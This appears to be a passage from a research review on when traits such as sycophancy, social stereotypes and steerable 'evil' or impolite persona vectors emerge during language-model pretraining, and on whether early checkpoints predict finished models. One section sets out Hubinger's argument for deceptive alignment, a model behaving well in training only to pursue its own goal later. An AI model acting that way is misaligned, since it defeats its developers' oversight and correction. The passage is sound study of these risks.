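The subtraction gives some direction even in an untrained network, because different texts produce different activations, so researchers need to check that the direction is related to the trait. Yang and colleagues tested theirs by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it from them. They checked that sycophancy rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it.

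Researchers can also check a method by shuffling the labels. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) used activations to help predict on which questions a finished model would change its answer under pressure. Using the activations reduced the error of a baseline prediction by up to 26 per cent. With shuffled labels, the reduction was at most 2 per cent, so the method wasn't just finding patterns in noise.

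If a direction passes all these checks, the model represents the trait, but it may not tend to act on it. A model that predicts novels, for example, has to represent cruelty to predict what a cruel character will say next. The direction $v$ depends only on the difference between the averages $m_{+}$ and $m_{-}$, so two models could have the same $v$ even if, on ordinary prompts, one model's activations are usually close to $m_{+}$ and the other's are usually close to $m_{-}$.

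Steering doesn't show that a model has a tendency, because the researcher causes the change in its activations. It shows what the model would do if its activations moved along $v$, but they might never do so without intervention. Evidence of a tendency has to come from what the model does on ordinary prompts without steering.

### Multiple-choice questions

A model has to produce only one token to answer a multiple-choice question, but it also has to know that the token stands for an option. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave sets of opinion-survey questions to three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) and recorded which option number had the highest logit. Each model chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set.

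Liu and colleagues chose not to interpret these answers as values, because nobody had trained the models to answer in that format. If they had interpreted them that way, a model would have appeared to agree with Democrats whenever the most common Democratic answer was listed first, and reversing the options could have reversed its apparent politics. All three models had finished pretraining, so a checkpoint from the first few per cent of pretraining is unlikely to handle the format better.

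The same problem can look like sycophancy. One test in Yang and colleagues' study gives the model two accounts of the same dispute, one from each side, and asks whether the writer was in the wrong. A model counts as sycophantic if it labels both writers "not in the wrong". A model that gives every input that label would get the highest possible sycophancy score, even though its answers don't depend on who is asking.

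A fixed answer can also hide a bias. BBQ, a test of social bias, has three options per question: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one meaning "unknown". Its basic score is

$$2 \times \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{all answers except "unknown"}} - 1$$

BBQ's three kinds of answer appear about equally often in each position, so a model that always chooses A picks as many stereotyped answers as anti-stereotyped ones. It scores $2 \times \tfrac12 - 1 = 0$, the same as an unbiased model. Yahia and colleagues found strong letter preferences and BBQ scores near zero in two OLMo 2 models throughout training, although tests with paired sentences did detect bias in the same models.

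The usual remedy is to ask every question with the options in both orders. Tice and colleagues did this for their scenarios about AI misbehaviour, with four wordings of the prompt in each order, and averaged the eight results. Averaging removes the advantage of the first option, but it doesn't reveal whether the model read the options. Suppose a model answers by position on a fraction $b$ of the questions, and on the rest chooses the misaligned action with probability $m$. Its average score is

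$$\frac{b}{2} + (1-b)\,m$$

For the model trained on ordinary data, the score of 45 per cent could mean $b = 0$ and $m = 0.45$, but it could also mean $b = 0.9$ and $m = 0$, in which case the model never chose the misaligned action when it took account of the options. The second reading is unlikely because another model in the same study, which had the same practice with the format, scored 9 per cent, and that is possible only if its $b$ was at most 0.18. Researchers can also estimate $b$ directly by counting how often a model switches to the other action when the order of the options changes.

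Tice and colleagues gave the base models practice with multiple-choice questions by adding about a billion tokens of them late in training. The same approach can't prepare an early checkpoint for testing, because the extra training would change its weights.

Researchers can screen for comprehension without changing the model's weights. They ask questions with known answers in the same format as the disposition test and exclude any checkpoint that fails, as Huang and Cai did. A checkpoint that passes may still misunderstand harder questions, so it helps to vary the wording too. Huang and Cai stated the user's opinion both directly and through a negation. If a user says "not wrong" instead of "acceptable", a model that merely repeats the last verdict it read will move toward "wrong" and away from the user's opinion. Averaging the results from the two wordings cancels much of this error.

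### Replies scored by a judge

Free writing is closest to how people use a finished model, and it requires the most skill from the model. Because base models had not learned the chat format, Yang and colleagues gave them a plain question-and-answer prompt. The models often went on to invent questions of their own, and the researchers filtered out those outputs. In their test of social sycophancy, which another model judged, they scored base models only on coherent replies.

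Filtering out incoherent replies is reasonable, but it changes the sample. A weak model may write coherently mainly on the easier questions, so its score and a later model's may cover different questions. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered coherently would avoid this. The judge can also be too harsh or too lenient. Yang and colleagues had the same judge score replies written by people as a reference point.

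A weak model may also be unable to keep to an answer. One of Yang and colleagues' tests counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. The three base models did so 59 to 78 per cent of the time, but some of those changes could be due to instability rather than sycophancy.

Huang and Cai used a neutral turn to separate yielding to pressure from reversals that happen without it. In this turn, the user only mentions having looked at the question again that evening. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B had a 46 per cent chance of reversing its verdict after this remark. An opposing opinion from the user raised the chance by 24 percentage points, to about 70 per cent. Without the neutral turn, the full 70 per cent would have looked like the effect of pressure, which accounted for only about a third of it.

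Even well-controlled tests can give conflicting results because they measure different things under the same name. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 checkpoints from five model families. The base models all deferred to a claim in the prompt but seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected. Huang and Cai found that most models did yield to objections before post-training. However, they had written the model's first answer themselves, and a model may give up a planted answer more easily than its own.

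### Propensity as an ideal band

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a formal way to separate what a model tends to do from what it is able to do. They give each question an ideal band, the range of a propensity within which a model is likely to answer correctly. The chance of success is

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

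where $\theta$ is the model's propensity and $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the band. The number $a$ sets how sharply success falls at the ends, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak is 1.

In the example of a choice between a certain $10 and two gambles, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. A model at −1, the middle of the band, is certain to choose correctly. With $a = 1.65$, a model at either end of the band chooses correctly about half the time, and a very cautious model at 3 does so about 4 per cent of the time.

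Capability is a special case. If too much of a quality never hurts, $u$ is infinite and the last factor equals 1, which leaves

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - l)\big)$$

This is a standard curve from research on exams, where $\theta$ is the student's ability and $l$ is the difficulty of the question.

The band needs two ends because a single number, such as its midpoint, can be the same for very different questions. Attitudes to risk make no difference to a spelling question, so its band covers the whole scale, with a midpoint of 0. A question that only a perfectly neutral model gets right has a band with the same midpoint but zero width.

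Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions so that a wrong answer would usually indicate a propensity and not a lack of skill. Each question had three options. Two suited models with opposite biases, and the third was a poor choice for any strongly biased model. Including the third option lowered the score of a model that guessed. GPT-4.1 used a written guide to estimate each question's band, and the researchers found the value of $\theta$ that best explained a model's right and wrong answers.

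The estimates have some predictive value. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right from the capabilities each question required. They measured its accuracy as the chance it ranked a random success above a random failure. Adding information about propensities raised that chance by 1.9 percentage points on unfamiliar benchmarks but made no significant difference on familiar ones.

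All twelve models in the study could already follow instructions. The formula requires only a list of right and wrong answers, so in principle it applies to any checkpoint. But no written question is easy for a model that can barely read. A checkpoint that picks options at random gets about a third of the questions right in every band, so its answers contain no information about $\theta$.

The fitting procedure may return a number even when a model's answers don't support one. It put OpenAI's o1 at −0.94 on the scale for introversion, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the model as leaning introverted. But the standard error was 1.96, and the fit explained essentially none of the variation in o1's answers. If this can happen with a capable model, an early checkpoint would need to pass at least a comprehension screen before researchers could interpret its $\theta$. Comparing the probabilities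 of the options' full text could make the test less demanding, but the checkpoint would still have to understand the situation in the question.

### When a tendency began

If a sound test first detects a tendency at some checkpoint, the tendency began no later than that checkpoint and may have begun much earlier.

Developers save only some checkpoints, which limits how early dispositions can be measured. The main OLMo 2 1B run has six from before step 30,000, so Yahia and colleagues added a second run from the same starting weights, with a checkpoint every thousand steps. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows directions for traits such as malice and flattery from 0.2 per cent of the way through pretraining in OLMo 3, and from 1.4 per cent in Apertus. The directions for different traits were already distinct at the first Apertus checkpoint, but the model had trained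 on 210 billion tokens by then, so they could have formed at any point before that.

The number of test pairs also affects when a preference can be detected. Suppose a checkpoint truly favours the stereotype in 55 per cent of cases. With 1,677 pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the preference is clearly distinguishable from 50 per cent. With 72 pairs, the standard error is 5.9 points, and the same preference can't be distinguished from chance. A researcher using the smaller set would detect the preference only after it had grown, and so would date its appearance to later in training.

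The choice of test can also change when a disposition seems to appear. A bias might show up in paired sentences long before the model can answer a multiple-choice question. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice test might then date the bias to the point when the model learned what the answer letters meant.

A faulty checkpoint can also mislead researchers. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B performed like an untrained model at steps 4,000, 6,000 and 11,000, although the surrounding checkpoints were normal. They left those three out of their main comparison. A researcher with only those three checkpoints would have concluded that the model had learned nothing by step 11,000.

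To also set an earliest date for when a tendency appeared, researchers need a checkpoint that lacked it. A negative result is good evidence of absence only if the checkpoint passed a comprehension screen and the test was large enough to detect a weak tendency. Very early checkpoints usually fail the screen, so for most tendencies the earliest possible date remains step 0.

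## What appears in the first few per cent of pretraining, and where does it come from?

One per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining is about 59 billion tokens, or roughly the text of 450,000 novels. If researchers detect a tendency that early, it could easily have come from the data. To find its source, they need to know what a model learns first.

### Words, then pairs, then phrases

A language model first learns how common each token is, then which tokens tend to follow which, and then longer patterns. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, so a unigram is a single token and a bigram is a pair.

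In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this order with artificial text. They counted the tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens in the Pile, the text used to train Pythia, and used the counts to generate two kinds of text. In unigram text, each token is drawn independently, so common tokens appear often but in random order. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that has learned only token frequencies predicts unigram text very well, but a model that has learned more about English does worse because its predictions rely on grammar that the text lacks.

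The loss on both kinds of text should therefore fall and then rise, and it did. In Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, it was lowest between steps 64 and 256, less than 0.2 per cent of the way through training, and then rose until about step 1,000. It reached its lowest point earlier on unigram text than on bigram text, and changing the random seed made very little difference. In the larger models the loss later fell again, probably because they had learned to infer the kind of text from the preceding tokens.

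Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar order with real sentences that none of their models had trained on. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint, they used three numbers to predict the log-probability the model gave each word: the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and how similar it was in meaning to the preceding words.

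Early in training, word frequency became the strongest influence on the models' predictions. When its influence peaked, the three numbers together explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in those predictions. As longer patterns gained influence and frequency lost it, the three numbers explained less of the variance, especially in large models, but after the first 128 steps they always explained at least half. Even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the preceding words justified.

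Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models on the same web text, using six seeds for each of the three designs. From step 80 onwards, after about 42 million tokens of training, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more across seeds and designs. The random start therefore had little effect on the models' word predictions, even this early.

### Why frequency comes first

Part of the reason is that every position in a text provides evidence about how common "the" is, but only the positions after "San" provide evidence about "San Francisco". The network described earlier, whose output layer starts at zero, shows how this affects learning. Its earlier layers turn each input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and training on one input affects another in proportion to the overlap between their lists. Suppose the overlap is $c$ for unrelated inputs and $c + d$ for inputs that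 end in the same token. One training step then changes the logit of token $i$ on a new input by

$$\eta\left[\,c\left(f_i - \frac{1}{V}\right) + d\,w\left(q_i - \frac{1}{V}\right)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $f_i$ is token $i$'s share of the text. The share of all positions that follow the token that ends the new input is $w$, and $q_i$ is the share of those positions where token $i$ comes next.

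The first term is the same for every input and depends only on how common token $i$ is. The second depends on the frequency of the pair, $w q_i$, which can't be higher than the frequency of its second token, $f_i$. So for common tokens, the first term is usually larger unless $d$ is much larger than $c$.

In an untrained GPT-2, $c$ is large because the lists for unrelated inputs point in similar directions. In networks with gated units, $c$ starts near zero, so this argument doesn't explain why they also learn frequencies first, though they may develop a shared direction in the first few steps. Belrose and colleagues suggest a more general reason why networks learn frequencies first. They write the expected loss as a sum in which the first terms depend on simple averages of the data and later terms depend on combinations of more and more tokens. The later terms start out very small, so learning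 the simple statistics reduces the loss more at first.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) estimates when a model learns each token and finds that it also learns rare tokens substantially later than common ones.

Learning simple statistics first is a learning disposition that very different networks share. What those statistics are depends on the text.

### Preferences that come from word counts

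Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's pretraining text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, used such cases to find out what a model relies on when it has to say which of two countries is larger. They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small number of solved comparisons. At each checkpoint, they fitted a formula for the probability that the model would choose the first country:

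$$P = \sigma\left(a + b\ln\frac{n_1}{n_2} + k\ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are how often the model has seen each name so far, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the true areas. The constant $a$ captures any preference for the country that the question mentions first or last. Chan and colleagues removed one term at a time and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices.

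When comparing countries by area, the models at first mostly chose the country that had appeared more often in their training data. This tendency peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Many models then chose by position, favouring either the first country or the last. The models learned to compare the areas only if solved comparisons made up at least 0.1 per cent of the training data.

Chan and colleagues then selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often. The early preference became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the solved comparisons too. This is good evidence that word counts cause the preference, although choosing different text also changes the topics the model is trained on.

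The same preference appears in much larger models trained without the extra comparisons. Chan and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to make nine kinds of comparison, including between countries, films and people, each in two directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller. At the first available checkpoint, after nine billion tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of the answers in 15 of the 18 tests, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The model tended to choose the more frequent name whichever question it got, so it was not misjudging size.

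A model's reliance on word frequency can also look like a social attitude. In the data that Yahia and colleagues published for Pythia 1B, the share of sentence pairs about race in which the model favoured the stereotype fell from 44 per cent at step 0 to 26 per cent at step 64, then returned to 44 per cent by step 256. With 508 pairs, a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. It came around when Pythia models depend most on token frequencies, and many pairs differ only in which group they name, so a likely explanation is that the model favoured the sentence with the more common group name. A researcher with only the step 64 checkpoint might instead conclude that the model strongly opposed racial stereotypes.

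### When stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues used the paired sentences described earlier to examine more than 780 checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Pythia and DataDecide model families. The table gives the percentage of CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs in which OLMo 2 1B favoured the stereotype. The first five rows come from the extra run with frequent early checkpoints, and the last two come from the main run.

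| Step | Share of pretraining | All pairs | Gender | Social class and occupation | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1 | 56.9 | 47.4 | 20.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 44.3 | 57.5 | 48.9 | 27.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 47.7 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 27.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.26% | 54.0 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 40.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.52% | 55.9 | 60.0 | 64.2 | 35.1 |
| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 43.2 |

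Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquires its bias within the first 6.82 per cent of pretraining, when the score rises most sharply. But by step 10,000, about 0.5 per cent of the way through pretraining, the overall score had already moved about 70 per cent of the way from its starting value to its final one.

Some of this increase may not be bias, because the scores at step 0 reflect how the tokenizer splits the words, and that effect probably fades as the model learns. Yahia and colleagues therefore also compared the model's preferences with its training text. They measured how strongly the text associates two words, such as "Italy" and "lazy", by their pointwise mutual information:

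$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

$P(u,v)$ is how often the two words appear within 40 words of each other, and the denominator is how often they would do so by chance. If "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as expected by chance and "diligent" half as often, their PMIs are 1 and −1, a difference of 2 in favour of the stereotype.

For each checkpoint, Yahia and colleagues calculated the correlation between these differences and the model's preferences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained networks showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards the correlation was positive and statistically significant in OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. At step 2,000, OLMo 2 1B was 0.1 per cent of the way through pretraining and could barely predict text. When predicting the last word of a story passage, it was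 about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 700 equally likely words.

This supports the view that the model learns stereotypes the same way it learns which other words go together. Yahia and colleagues also point out that bias and general language ability rise together, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 across checkpoints. The correlation is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will be strongly correlated.

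The overall bias changed very little after pretraining. OLMo 2 1B scored 59.7 per cent at the end of pretraining and 59.7 per cent as a finished assistant. Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the two versions produce the bias in the same way. They added noise to the model's representation of the group or profession in a sentence, which disrupted the preference. They then replaced one of the disrupted activations with the original and measured how much of the preference returned:

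$$\frac{\text{restored} - \text{disrupted}}{\text{original} - \text{disrupted}}$$

A value of 1 means the preference was fully restored. Activations from the base model restored the assistant's preference about as well as the assistant's own did, and vice versa. The same held for small Qwen and Llama models, so post-training seems to leave the mechanism largely intact.

### Does the bias come from the seed or the data?

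Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds, which set both the starting weights and the data order. All ten followed a similar path, and their final scores had standard deviations of 1.2 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. The scores for physical appearance spanned 19.44 points, but as noted earlier, chance alone could explain that.

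Choosing a seed for its bias score wouldn't make a model reliably fairer, because the seed closest to an even split on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the ranking of the seeds kept changing during training.

The 25 data recipes had a somewhat larger effect. Yahia and colleagues tested models of about one billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of text, and found that scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.1 on StereoSet. Some of that variation must come from chance differences between training runs. If chance changes the scores as much as it does in the smaller Pythia models, the recipes account for a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet.

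The clearest effect came from strict filtering. A model trained on a broad web collection called DCLM-Baseline scored 59.2 per cent on CrowS-Pairs. A model trained on only the top three per cent of that collection, as ranked by a classifier for educational text, scored 52.0 per cent, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. But the same filter lowered the StereoSet score by only two points, which could be chance. Other filters had inconsistent effects. Keeping the top ten per cent by a different classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

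Every recipe still produced a model that favoured stereotypes on average. The bias could nevertheless come from the data, because all the recipes consist largely of text by people who share many of the same stereotypes.

The seed seems to matter more in Tang and Jiang's 2022 study of BERT and RoBERTa, where gender-bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.6 between seeds. The scores also kept changing late in training. In RoBERTa, the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" had a standard deviation across late checkpoints of 21 to 95 per cent of its average, depending on the profession. The ratio was no steadier for common professions than for rare ones. Tang and Jiang therefore argued against treating gender bias as an innate property of an architecture and its training text.

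The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. With a correlation of 0.6, the seed can still have a large effect on how a model treats one profession. But if these effects are independent across professions, averaging over all 923 makes them about 30 times smaller. The seed can therefore change whether a model links "she" more strongly with "librarian" or with "dancer" while hardly changing how stereotyped the model is overall.

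### Persona vectors in early checkpoints

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues searched 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B for four traits that are closer to what people usually mean by a personality: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers can add to make the model's output show a trait.

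Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers gave them text to continue. Each prompt described a character named Alex and began a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". In one version Alex wants to cause harm, and in the other he wants to help. Another model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded any that didn't reach 50 on both. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations for the remaining continuations of each kind. To steer a model, they added this direction to its activations $h$ at one layer while it wrote:

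$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing $v$ by its length keeps only its direction, and $\mu$ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so $c$ gives the size of the push relative to a typical activation. $c$ was 0.5 for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness in Olmo 3, and 0.3 for humour. Scaling by $\mu$ matters because activations change greatly in size during early training.

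The first usable vectors appeared 0.22 per cent of the way through pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. The directions may have formed earlier, because earlier checkpoints couldn't write coherently enough or didn't express the trait when asked. At 21 billion tokens, the model was given the start of a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors, and it wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

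As a check, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random directions and with vectors from shuffled labels. These had almost no effect or reduced the trait. The real early vectors had effects three to ten times as large, so they are specific to their traits.

The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that crude malice is common online and easy to imitate, while humour takes more skill. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training data. They also applied weaker steering for humour, which makes the comparison less fair.

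Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, although later vectors generally worked better. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. But only about nine per cent ($0.3^2$) of the earliest vectors' squared length lies along the final direction.

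The final direction is also an imperfect standard. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, the similarity between any two of the three versions was below 0.5, even at the same checkpoint. Yet each version could steer the model towards evil in other kinds of text, so a trait may correspond to a group of related directions. What the vectors expressed also changed during training. For example, cruelty for pleasure became more common in the continuations used to extract the evil vector.

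Apertus 8B gave broadly similar results. Usable vectors existed at its first available checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining, and humour was easier to steer than in Olmo 3. Most early vectors also worked on the finished assistant, but vectors for evil from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it.

### Does pretraining set the persona?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results support the claim that pretraining gives a model the ability to represent and express these traits. Their conclusion that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume" is broader than those results support.

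The researchers prompted for the trait and kept only continuations that showed it. A model that was merely good at continuing text would pass this test, because it would write about a cruel Alex when the prompt described one and a kind Alex otherwise.

The finished base model had a working evil vector, but it almost never wrote anything evil unless someone asked for it or changed its activations. On neutral prompts without steering, it averaged 1.6 out of 100 for evil.

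The steering results show that post-training in Olmo 3 doesn't erase directions formed in early pretraining. Training on example conversations weakened the effect of steering towards impoliteness but not towards the other traits. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell only when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. These results fit the persona selection model, the idea that pretraining produces a model that can play many characters and post-training brings out one of them.

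## Does early behaviour predict the finished model?

Persona vectors from early checkpoints can still steer a finished assistant, but they don't show how it will behave without steering. Whether developers can predict that behaviour from an early checkpoint depends on path dependence, the degree to which the details and order of training affect a finished model's behaviour.

Path dependence covers several claims, and some can be true while others are false:

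- **Runs vary.** Two runs that differ only in their random seeds produce models that behave differently.
- **A half-trained model predicts the finished one.** Someone who pauses a run and examines the model can tell how that run will end.
- **Circuits survive.** A circuit is a group of weights that together do one job. If circuits survive, those that form early still do the same job at the end.

For example, if every run went through the same stages and ended with the same model, a checkpoint would predict the finished model very well even though runs didn't vary at all.

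High path dependence would make early safety checks informative. A developer could test a model while it was still simple enough to inspect, and the result would probably still hold at the end of training. The effects of early interventions, such as filtering text about AI out of the pretraining data, would also be more likely to last. With low path dependence, later training could replace the circuits the developer had tested, and the result would no longer hold. But similar training runs would produce similar models, so a developer could learn about a new model from an older one trained in much the same way.

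### Deceptive alignment with high and low path dependence

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger used this distinction to argue that machine learning produces deceptive models by default. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. Tests of behaviour during training can't tell it apart from a model that shares its developers' aims, because the two act exactly alike there, and which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

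Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data found that some copies generalised alike and others very differently, which suggests high path dependence. Small networks learning arithmetic suggest low path dependence, because they can spend a long time on poor solutions and then arrive at the exact algorithm, whatever happened earlier in training. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of the comparisons between SGD and random sampling described earlier.

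The argument assumes that training is demanding enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could meet that standard. One has exactly the developers' goal, one aims to find out what the developers want and do it, and one is deceptive.

If path dependence is high, the most likely outcome is the one gradient descent can reach by a short route with large gains at each step. Early in training, a model has only a rough substitute for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Training could correct such a goal until it was exact, but each correction would improve performance less than the one before. Training could also replace the goal with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what its developers want,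 but that pointer would have to be exact too. For example, a duckling that identifies its mother as the first thing it sees will follow a person if it sees one first.

Hubinger argues that the deceptive route needs only one simple change, making the rough goal long-term. A model that aims to collect coins indefinitely, and knows that it is in training, has a reason to do whatever its trainers want for now. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows, so there is no further training pressure to correct the goal.

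If this is right, an early safety check would help only if it examined the model's goals, because those rough goals would last. A model that doesn't yet know it is in training would pass a test for deception, since it has no reason to deceive its trainers.

If path dependence is low, the route doesn't matter, and Hubinger compares the three kinds of model by simplicity and speed. Suppose that a model consists of knowledge of the world, a way of planning and a goal. The number of bits needed to describe it is then roughly

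$$K(\text{knowledge}) + K(\text{planning}) + K(\text{goal})$$

All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning, so their descriptions differ only in how they specify the goal. A model with the developers' exact goal needs a full description of what they want, while a pointer to what they want takes fewer bits. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, so its description can stay short however complicated the developers' aims are. Speed favours the honest models, because a deceptive one has to do extra reasoning to work out that it should behave as the developers want.

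Both versions of the argument are speculative. Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly into parts, and the simplicity experiments described earlier measured the answers of small networks rather than the goals of large ones. Hubinger also guessed that pretraining alone would not make a language model deceptive, because predicting text is a simple enough objective for training to instil directly. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton assumes that developers will combine pretraining with human feedback and considers deception very unlikely. Wheaton says deception depends on four properties, including goal-directed behaviour.

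### How much models give in to users

Sycophancy is easier to measure than deception. Huang and Cai tracked it across 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, including 504 from pretraining. They used 240 short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They measured yielding by how much more likely a model was, on average, to reverse its planted verdict after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark described earlier.

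In Olmo 3 7B, this amount rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when the developers added data containing instructions. The chance that the model reversed its verdict after an opposing opinion rose by about 0.21, while the chance after a neutral remark fell by about 0.14. About two-fifths of the increase therefore came from the model keeping its verdict more often after neutral remarks.

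The jump also appeared only in conversations where the model had already answered. When the user stated an opinion in the same message as the question, Olmo 3 7B followed it about as much before the new data as after.

Other models developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave in to users at its first available checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52 checkpoints. Apertus 8B went from 0.10 at the end of pretraining to 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Data, training method and model size often changed together, so Huang and Cai don't claim to have isolated a cause.

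Across 29 models, the amount a model yields typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the finished one, rising in some and falling in others. A base model is therefore a rough guide to how much the models built from it will yield, but a change of that size can matter when the starting amount is small. On a separate set of factual claims, the base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.06, and three assistants built from it scored 0.12, 0.22 and 0.25.

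### Which questions they give in on

Two models can give in to users equally often on average but do so on different questions. On the question about peanut cookies, the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 when the user disagreed. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same Llama base, the chance rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

Huang and Cai tested how well earlier checkpoints predict this pattern. Some questions are shaky even without pressure, so they first predicted a finished model's pattern from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. This left a total squared error $E_0$ on questions they had held back. Then they added that checkpoint's own pattern of yielding, which left an error $E_1$. The share of the remaining error that the pattern removes is

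$$I = 1 - \frac{E_1}{E_0}$$

The table gives this share for six finished models. A sibling is another assistant built from the same base model. Preference training means learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Finished model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 15% | 46% | 92% | 11% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 9% | 92% | 93% | 14% |
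| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 4% | 41% | 93% | 17% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 14% | 90% | 94% | 21% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3% | 44% | 85% | 19% |
| Tülu 3 70B | −1% | 69% | 98% | 44% |

For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, compared with 19 per cent for the best sibling and 3 per cent for the base model. Huang and Cai looked most closely at Olmo 3 7B, K2-Horizon 3.7B and Apertus 8B. No pretraining checkpoint of these three models removed more than 15 per cent, even when the model already yielded a great deal.

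During pretraining, the pattern usually changed from one checkpoint to the next. In the Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, using one checkpoint's pattern to predict the next checkpoint's typically reduced the remaining error by only 1 to 13 per cent. K2-Horizon's pattern was steadier during mid-training, but post-training replaced it.

Pretraining checkpoints are more informative than these figures suggest, because the figures exclude what the answers given without pressure already predict. For some checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and the base of Tülu 3, those answers alone explained 30 to 45 per cent of the variation in the finished model's pattern. An early checkpoint can therefore help identify some of the questions on which a model will be unsteady. Adding the base model's internal activations removed a further 7 per cent of the error for the 7B Olmo models and 17 to 18 per cent for the 32B ones.

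The high figures after preference training are less surprising because little training usually remains at that point. A checkpoint from this stage can still help someone decide which questions to check. Huang and Cai listed the 20 per cent of questions on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most. A list made from the model's own checkpoint after preference training was 90 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for a list made from a sibling model and 20 per cent for a random list.

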